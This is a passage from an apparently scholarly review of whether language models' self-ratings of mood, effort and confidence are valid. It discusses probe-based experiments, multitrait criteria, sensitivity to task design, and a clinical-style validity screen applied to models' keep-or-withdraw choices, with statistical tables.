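The timing of the steering also mattered in Llama 3B. Steering only the conversation before the question had almost no effect on ratings of wellbeing, interest or impulsivity. Steering from the question onwards had most or all of the effect of steering throughout. For focus, however, steering before the question produced 29% of the full effect. This model's ratings seem to depend mainly on its activations while it answers, and only slightly on the earlier state that the question asks about.

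### Four ratings that overlap

If a rating of interest measures interest, it should follow the interest probe more closely than the other three. Even after the question, a rating had its strongest link with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give 8. In Llama 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this. On average, though, ratings were linked to their own probes slightly more strongly than chance would predict (p = 0.013), so they had some specific content.

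The experiment also fails a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. Ratings of different states correlated with each other at 0.23 on average, more than ratings correlated with their own probes (about 0.05 before the question and 0.20 after it). The probes correlated with each other at an average of −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it, so the correlation between ratings doesn't seem to come from the states that the probes detect.

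Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The links between a model's ratings of itself and its ratings of the user ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. The links with its ratings of "the assistant", meaning the model in the third person, were only slightly stronger overall, at 0.31 to 0.44, and for focus the link with the user was stronger. Much of a self-rating could therefore come from the general tone of the conversation. Similarly, in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, predictions about "you" did no better than predictions about AI in general.

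Larger models' ratings of different states were less correlated with each other, but the ratings didn't follow the probes for their own states more specifically. The experiment used only one wording for each question and didn't let the models reason first, so other formats could give better results.

### The same experiment with knowledge

These results may not carry over to knowledge, because some evidence suggests that stated confidence works differently. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B stores a confidence signal as it finishes an answer, before anyone asks for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi point out this contrast and cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which removing a request for confidence barely changed the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers.

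To adapt the experiment to knowledge ratings, researchers would have to build the probe from questions that the model reliably gets right or wrong, because a probe based on instructions to sound confident or doubtful would detect tone. A model's stored knowledge also doesn't change over ten turns of conversation, so they would need to compare many questions, or add a document containing the answer and check whether the probe's reading and the rating both change.

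The other traits should be the ones most likely to be confused with knowledge, such as how hard the question is for people, how common its subject is and how long the answer is. Each would need its own rating and independent measure. The model could rate how likely another model is to answer correctly, instead of rating the user. The control question should ask for a number in the same format, to separate the effect of asking about knowledge from the effect of asking for a digit.

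Ratings of knowledge are easier to validate than ratings of mood because researchers can check whether the model's answers are correct. The mood experiment had no such way to settle disagreements between the probe and the rating.

### Seven ratings of the same answer

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence that self-ratings have distinct content. They gave 12 models 38 tasks, from coding and mathematics to translation and recognizing emotions. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Four concerned competence: its effort, its understanding of the problem, its ability to solve it and its confidence in the answer. The other three were affective: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem and whether it helped the model's goals.

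In most models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found two factors underlying the correlations between ratings, often matching the division between competence and affect. If every rating came from one general impression, there would be only one factor. The three smallest models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, did have only one. Their effort ratings also didn't fall as their other competence ratings rose, although one would expect them to if harder work goes with lower confidence.

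The two factors are evidence against the idea that a shared scale makes all of a model's ratings alike. But they are an easy test of discrimination, because pleasantness and knowledge have very different meanings. A model could also learn from human writing that ability goes with confidence and that pleasantness goes with self-esteem, then answer a questionnaire coherently without using any information about itself. Testing the difficulty view requires a harder comparison, between a model's rating of its own ability and its rating of how hard the task is for others.

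To test whether the format affected the ratings, the researchers had four of the models repeat a smaller set of tasks with ten phrases in place of the numbers. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 for the competence ratings and from 0.55 to 0.83 for the affective ones.

This is much better than the agreement between numbers and labels in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, whereas these four included GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so size may explain part of the difference. The two formats here were also very similar, since each phrase corresponded to one of the ten numbers. Campbell and Fiske would treat agreement between such similar formats mostly as reliability. Applying their third criterion would also require checking that confidence rated in numbers correlates more strongly with confidence rated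 in phrases than with, say, ability rated in numbers.

Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure, and the affective ratings had little value. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence, depending on model type and task difficulty. This somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favors ratings that did well by chance. Effort tended to work best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence more often worked best on recall.

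A simple average of the seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, with an AUROC about 0.07 to 0.12 lower. If all seven were noisy versions of one judgement, averaging them should have helped. Statistical models that learned how much weight to give each rating did better than confidence alone, which suggests that the ratings contain partly different information.

That information may still concern the type of task rather than the particular answer. The main AUROC figures combine many tasks, and average accuracy on the easier set ranged from 4% for the pronunciation of Japanese characters to 94% for recognizing a speaker's intent. Mixing easy and hard tasks could account for much of the result, as in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues.

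Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly address this concern. The competence ratings kept most of their predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of task difficulty and for the length of prompts and replies. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so reported effort doesn't depend on the task alone. But the models may differ in how high they rate effort in general, just as the 19 models the Pareto team studied differed in their thresholds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that the ratings come from introspection. To help settle the question, researchers could test whether a model's effort ratings predict its own failures better than another model's ratings do.

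In a further experiment, models considered their effort, ability or confidence before a difficult task and could decline to answer. Claude was right on 28.2% of the tasks when it had to answer them all. Among the tasks it chose to answer, it was right on 35.2% after considering its confidence and 39.4% after considering its effort. Declining at random would have left accuracy at about 28%, so Claude had some information about which tasks it would get right.

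It is less clear that thinking about effort improved Claude's judgement, because Claude may just have declined more tasks. The F1 score the researchers used to measure the quality of these decisions also rose, from 0.49 when Claude considered confidence to 0.59 when it considered effort, but a model that declined every task would have scored 0.84. Gemini hardly benefited from any of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% when it considered effort.

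### Questionnaires with blurred scales

Models' answers can also be reliable without distinguishing related traits. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item work questionnaire on behalf of real Lithuanian employees. Each model completed it for 100 people, using profiles with details such as age, education and job. Its 12 subscales cover attitudes to change, engagement and performance. These are not self-ratings, but they use the same kind of numerical scale.

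The researchers checked whether the subscales remained distinct with a measure called the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

HTMT = average correlation between items from different subscales / average correlation between items from the same subscale

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether pairs of subscales were distinct by dividing the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation between items within the same subscale. They counted a pair as distinct if the ratio was below 0.85. For example, a pair with correlations of 0.54 between subscales and 0.60 within them has a ratio of 0.90 and fails. On average, 67% of the pairs failed in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the answers of the 263 employees in the full survey. The questionnaire's subscales are therefore not perfectly distinct even in people's answers, but only one of the 37 models did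 as well as the employees.

The same models gave stable answers. Among the 31 that completed repeated runs, the median intraclass correlation was 0.87, above a published figure of 0.78 for people. Repeating the questionnaire would not have revealed that the subscales were merging.

In the response logs, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė noticed that a model might choose a point on the scale early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for items with similar wording. If one simulated employee got mostly 4s and another mostly 3s, all the items would rise and fall together, which could blur the subscales. A model might also form one impression of the person, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every subscale. The researchers treat both explanations as hypotheses. They calculated the ratios only for questionnaires answered in a single reply, so they couldn't check whether asking about each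 subscale separately would keep the subscales distinct.

The models' answers responded appropriately to differences between people, even though the models failed to separate the traits they were rating. When the researchers changed only whether someone was a manager, the answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the average difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. Changing only the person's gender shifted the answers by 0.06, and the real data showed no significant gender difference.

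### How much the task design matters

The format of a task can also change a model's answers, and with them the meaning of its confidence. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The 12 task designs varied in whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together (and in which order) or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

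Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When the researchers changed the design but kept the model and tweets the same, the median fell to 0.76. The table shows how much each source of variation changed the estimated share of tweets with each label, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
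|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 3,000 tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

Task design caused about seven times as much spread as sampling, and about 15 times as much as repeated runs. The variance from all sources together, including the choice of model, was 76.7 times the variance from sampling alone for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. Task design also affected human labellers, but less. Their estimates varied by 3.3 and 2.7 points across five versions of the task, while the models' estimates varied by 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. This comparison is approximate because the human and model versions were not identical.

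All seven models stated lower confidence when they were given six tweets at a time, with an average drop of 6.6 points for offensive language. Some of this drop could be justified if models label tweets less accurately in batches. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the estimated share of offensive tweets by 2.3 points and lowering the share of hate speech by 1.0 point.

Reiter and colleagues then compared confidence with several kinds of agreement. The calibration error was 0.05 to 0.06 against the same model's label under another design, 0.07 to 0.10 against its label in another run of the same design, and 0.11 to 0.16 against the majority label from human annotators. The models' confidence therefore matched their own consistency better than their agreement with people. This resembles Kumaran's finding that ratings reflect a model's readiness to stand by its answer. However,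 people also disagree about hate speech, so the majority label is not a perfect criterion for knowledge.

The researchers conclude that confidence can't replace a comparison of task designs. This is right for estimates of how common hate speech is, because a confidence rating doesn't show which way another design would move the estimate. But confidence did help identify the tweets whose labels changed between designs, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.93 depending on the model and the label, and about 0.93 for GPT-5.4 on both labels. These figures use each tweet's average confidence, and a single rating from one design would probably identify these tweets less accurately.

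## Whether uninformative ratings can be screened out

The MMPI-3, a personality inventory, contains validity scales that help psychologists detect people who answer "true" to every item, deny every problem or exaggerate their symptoms. Psychologists check these scales first and don't interpret the other results if the validity scores pass certain limits. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) proposes a similar check for language models. Before calculating calibration or AUROC, a researcher would test whether a model's confidence varies at all with the correctness of its answers.

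Cacioli set out the idea in three papers in April 2026. The papers contained errors that changed their main results, and Cacioli replaced all three with a corrected version in November.

### Policies and introspection

In the main study, models chose whether to keep or withdraw each of their answers. A sceptic could object that such a choice is only a policy, a decision rule learned in training, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is a valid report. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, one of the April papers, Cacioli (2026) accepts that the choices are policies but replies that the screen tests only whether they contain item-level information. If a model keeps 99% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, its choices can't help anyone find the errors, and the same would be true if a random number generator had produced them.

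A policy can also be informative. In Kumaran's experiments, four models answered without reasoning beforehand, and all four withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both sets of questions, by 3 to 22 percentage points. This doesn't establish introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a model could produce the same self-report by representing its own state or by only processing the question.

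Passing the screen isn't evidence against the view that ratings follow general difficulty either, because such ratings would pass too.

### Four indices from one table

The screen uses two facts about each answer: whether it was right, and whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then decides which answers to keep:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
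| Keeps the answer | 63 | 21 |
| Withdraws the answer | 7 | 9 |

Cacioli calculates four indices from such a table and names them after scales in the MMPI-3.

| Index | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Confidence when wrong | 21 / (21 + 9) | 0.70 |
| Fp | Lack of confidence when right | 7 / (63 + 7) | 0.10 |
| RBS | Inversion | Fp − (1 − L) | −0.20 |
| TRIN | Dominance of one response | (63 + 21) / 100 | 0.84 |

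RBS is the share of right answers the model withdraws minus the share of wrong answers it withdraws. If RBS is above zero, the model is more likely to withdraw a right answer than a wrong one, so it shows less confidence in its right answers.

These are standard statistics under clinical names. The AUROC of a rating with only two values is (1 − RBS) / 2, or 0.60 here. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right is also closely related to RBS:

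r = −RBS × √((right × wrong) / (kept × withdrawn)) = 0.20 × √((70 × 30) / (84 × 16)) = 0.25

L and Fp can distinguish between models that have the same AUROC. A model that keeps every answer and a model that withdraws every answer both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an L of 1 and an Fp of 0, while the second has an L of 0 and an Fp of 1. A researcher can then try a fix that suits the problem, such as a question that makes it easier to express low confidence if the model keeps every answer.

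### The screening order

The current version of the screen has six steps:

1. Remove questions the model didn't answer, and any confidence values that the software filled in.
2. If TRIN is at least 0.95, record a warning. This never decides the verdict, because a very accurate model can have good reason to keep nearly everything.
3. If Fp is at least 0.50, the verdict is Invalid, provided the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.40. Otherwise it is Indeterminate.
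4. If L is at least 0.95, the verdict is Invalid, provided the lower end of its interval is above 0.90. Otherwise it is Indeterminate.
5. If RBS is above zero, the verdict is Invalid, provided its interval excludes zero. Otherwise it is Indeterminate.
6. If none of these limits applies, the verdict is Valid only when the whole interval for RBS lies below zero. Otherwise it is Indeterminate.

Estimating Fp requires at least ten right answers, estimating L requires at least ten wrong ones, and estimating RBS requires both. If RBS can't be estimated and no other index has determined the verdict, the model is classified as Uncertifiable.

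The invented model passes narrowly because the interval for its RBS, −0.39 to −0.04, barely excludes zero. With the same rates but half as many answers, the interval would include zero and the model would be classified as Indeterminate.

The number of errors matters most for detecting a model that is confident about everything. Even a model that keeps all its wrong answers must make at least 35 errors before L can classify it as Invalid, and one that keeps 95% of them must make at least 139. Ten of the 20 models in the main study made fewer than 35 errors.

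### A random policy that passed

In April, Cacioli tried the screen on eight artificial policies. One that kept 80% of its answers at random passed. The April paper treats this as the right result because the policy wasn't extreme, but the policy's choices contained no information about correctness. Passing the screen therefore can't show that a real model's confidence is informative.

The old rules had no equivalent of step 6. They counted RBS against a policy only when it was above zero, and a random policy's RBS falls below zero about half the time by chance. After adding the new condition, Cacioli simulated 2,000 runs of each policy, with 500 questions per run. The table shows the percentage of runs with each verdict, in the order Valid / Indeterminate / Invalid.

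| Artificial policy | 40 errors | 150 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every answer | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Keeps 80% at random | 3 / 95 / 2 | 2 / 95 / 3 |
| Keeps 97% at random | 4 / 66 / 30 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Keeps 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones | 77 / 23 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Keeps 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The random 80% policy now passes the screen about as often as a 95% interval should allow. The remaining difficulty comes mostly from having few errors. With 40 errors, the screen usually can't show that a model keeping 97% of its answers at random is uninformative, and it misses nearly a quarter of the weakly informative runs.

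### Results for 20 models

The questions come from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social cognition. After each answer, each of 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and separately whether to bet that it was right. The screen uses only the choice to keep or withdraw.

Cacioli's corrected analysis covers the 452 items with two possible answers and leaves out 72 free-text items, which a program had marked by string matching. Of the 168 apparent errors on the free-text items, 83 were correct answers in a different notation, such as "H₂O" with a subscript. The models had kept 80 of those 83, so the faulty marking made them look more confident about their errors than they were.

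One model is Invalid, four are Indeterminate and 15 are Valid. The table shows the five that didn't pass and three that did.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | 0.946 | 0.027 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.002 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.963 | 0.007 | 0.076 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.909 | 0.028 | 0.078 | Indeterminate |
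| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.517 | 0.378 | 0.084 | Indeterminate |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 0.594 | 0.299 | 0.104 | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.404 | 0.193 | 0.290 | Valid |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.307 | Valid |

The other Valid models are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, three Qwen models without the reasoning mode, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.

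Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking kept all but one of their wrong answers, but made too few errors for an Invalid verdict. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano used both responses, with no measurable link to correctness. GPT-5.4 nano is very close to the boundary and swaps verdicts with Gemma 3 1B if the free-text items are included.

The largest change from April concerns DeepSeek-R1. It had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text items, but the software recorded each refusal as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the scoring counted it as an error. As a result, R1 seemed to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones. On the 452 remaining items, R1 withdrew 422 of its 446 right answers and all six wrong ones. Its choices are useless as a filter because they discard nearly everything, but six errors are too few to tell whether the choices track correctness.

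A similar mistake affected numerical ratings in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a collection of answers and ratings from 33 models. For 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers, the software couldn't find a rating in the reply and filled in a confidence of 50. Removing those values raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800. A researcher can therefore mistake a default value filled in by software for response collapse in the model.

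The corrected verdicts are still provisional. Cacioli settled several of the new rules after seeing these data and hasn't yet tested them on new models or items. When Cacioli screened random halves of the items, only six of the 20 models received their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

### How much a pass means

A Valid verdict shows that confidence and correctness are related, but the relationship can be weak. In the April analysis, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18 among the models that passed. In the corrected analysis, it averaged about 0.22 among Valid models, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variance, and ranged from 0.104 to 0.322.

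Models with similar correlations can also behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong, and kept 27 other wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew 28 of its 47 wrong answers, along with 78 right ones. Haiku's withdrawals are more useful to someone who has time to check about a hundred answers, and Gemini's to someone who can check only three.

The April papers offered stronger evidence for the screen, but much of it was circular. Cacioli reported that L explained much of the variation between models in the share of wrong answers they withdrew minus the share of right answers they withdrew. That difference is (1 − L) − Fp, so L is part of the outcome it was supposed to explain. Cacioli acknowledged this and treated r as an independent test. However, r equals −RBS times a positive number, so it isn't independent either. Since a model must now have a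 reliably negative RBS to be Valid, comparing r between models that pass and those that fail would only restate the rule.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the screen against selective prediction, in which a system uses only its highest-confidence answers. It reported that AUROC was 2.81 standard deviations higher in models that passed than in models that failed. But it calculated AUROC from the same keep-or-withdraw choices on the same items as the screen, adding only the bets, and it included R1's misrecorded refusals. A further check was meant to screen the models on half the items and test them on the other half, but it used fixed verdicts instead of screening the models again on each half.

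In the November version, which replaces this paper too, Cacioli withdraws the claim that the screen predicts how well selective prediction works and presents the results only as descriptive. For example, keeping the more confident half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers raises accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, while doing the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it only from 94.7% to 95.0%.

### Where to cut a numerical rating

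To screen ratings from 0 to 100, a researcher has to choose a cut point and count every rating at or above it as high confidence. A cut at 50 ignores any differences among ratings above 50. If a model rates all its right answers at 95 and all its wrong ones at 60, its AUROC is 1. But with a cut at 50, all its ratings count as high confidence, so L is 1 and the model is classified as Invalid if it made enough errors.

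The choice of cut matters in practice because models rarely give low ratings. In the Atlas, 24 of the 33 models are Invalid with a cut at 50, but 28 or 29 are Valid with a cut between 90 and 95. Cacioli argues that both results are correct descriptions, since a rule that withholds answers rated below 50 would withhold almost nothing. That is reasonable, but an Invalid verdict on numerical ratings then shows only that one threshold is useless. The model may still rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones.

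The screen can also pass a model whose ratings are uninformative. Gemma 3 12B is classified as Valid with a cut at 95, although its ratings had an AUROC of 0.505 over the whole scale. Trying several cut points makes this error more likely, because an uninformative model can pass at any one of them. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut point in advance, ideally the threshold that the finished system will use, and reporting AUROC on the original ratings separately.

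Whatever the cut point, the screen requires answers that someone has marked, so it can't be used on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as the open conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. Checking whether repeated ratings agree doesn't require marked answers, but it tests only reliability.

### Whether a verdict carries over

Psychologists disagree about how well validity scales work. *Introduction to Assessment Special Section on Validity Scales in Personality Testing* (Erard, 2012) describes a review in which McGrath and colleagues narrowed more than 4,000 possible studies to 40 and found little evidence that indicators of response bias were useful in practice. Critics replied that the selection criteria were so strict that positive results were unlikely. In a later study of people claiming disability benefits, symptom scores were less closely related to other self-report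 measures among people with high scores on validity scales. Erard sided mostly with the critics but called for more research.

The equivalent test for language models is whether a verdict from one set of questions predicts how informative a model's confidence is elsewhere. The Atlas allows this test because it includes all 20 models from the main study. Each model answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the clearest mismatches.

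| Model | Verdict on keep-or-withdraw choices | AUROC of ratings on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Valid | 0.498 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Valid | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Valid | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invalid | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Indeterminate | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Indeterminate | 0.745 |

Three models that passed gave barely informative or uninformative ratings, and three that didn't pass gave fairly informative ones. Across the 20 models, Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.00 between AUROC on the two tests. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but a verdict from the first test clearly can't replace checking the second.

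The comparison doesn't show why the results differ, because both the response format and the questions changed, as they did in Oliveira's tests. The format probably matters for Gemma 3 1B, which rated 96% of its MMLU answers at exactly 100. It couldn't give nearly every answer the same number when it had to choose between keeping and withdrawing answers, and it withdrew about a third of them.

Results are much more stable when the format and the type of question stay the same. When the 20 models rated their answers to a second sample of MMLU questions, Cacioli found that their AUROC values on the two samples correlated at 0.88. GLM-5 also answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart. Its ratings in the two runs correlated at 0.71, and its AUROC was 0.697 in the first run and 0.759 in the second. A model's AUROC can therefore be fairly repeatable under one set of conditions and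 still be a poor guide to its AUROC under another.

The wording of the request also affects the verdict. Cacioli reanalysed 2024 data from Yang and colleagues, which covered 11 models, ten sets of questions and 17 ways of asking for confidence. With a cutoff of 90, between 19% and 60% of verdicts were Invalid, depending on the wording.

Subject matter has a smaller effect within MMLU. Averaged over the 33 models in the Atlas, AUROC was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. The pattern for any one model is mostly unreliable. When Cacioli split the questions in half and compared each model's profile across six subject groups between the halves, the median correlation was only about 0.16.

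Even on the same questions, AUROC can rise without a model getting better at assigning lower confidence to its errors. AUROC was 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.771 for the later Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that the older one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from making fewer confident errors. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, however, confidence on the remaining errors fell by 7.9 points, which is better evidence of improved self-assessment.

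Validity therefore depends on the model, the question format and the task together. Saying that Gemma 3 12B has valid confidence is incomplete, because its keep-or-withdraw choices were informative on one set of questions but its numerical ratings were close to chance on another.

Training a model to rate itself doesn't remove this dependence. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions, then tested them on other topics. The learned confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option, whether or not that option was correct.
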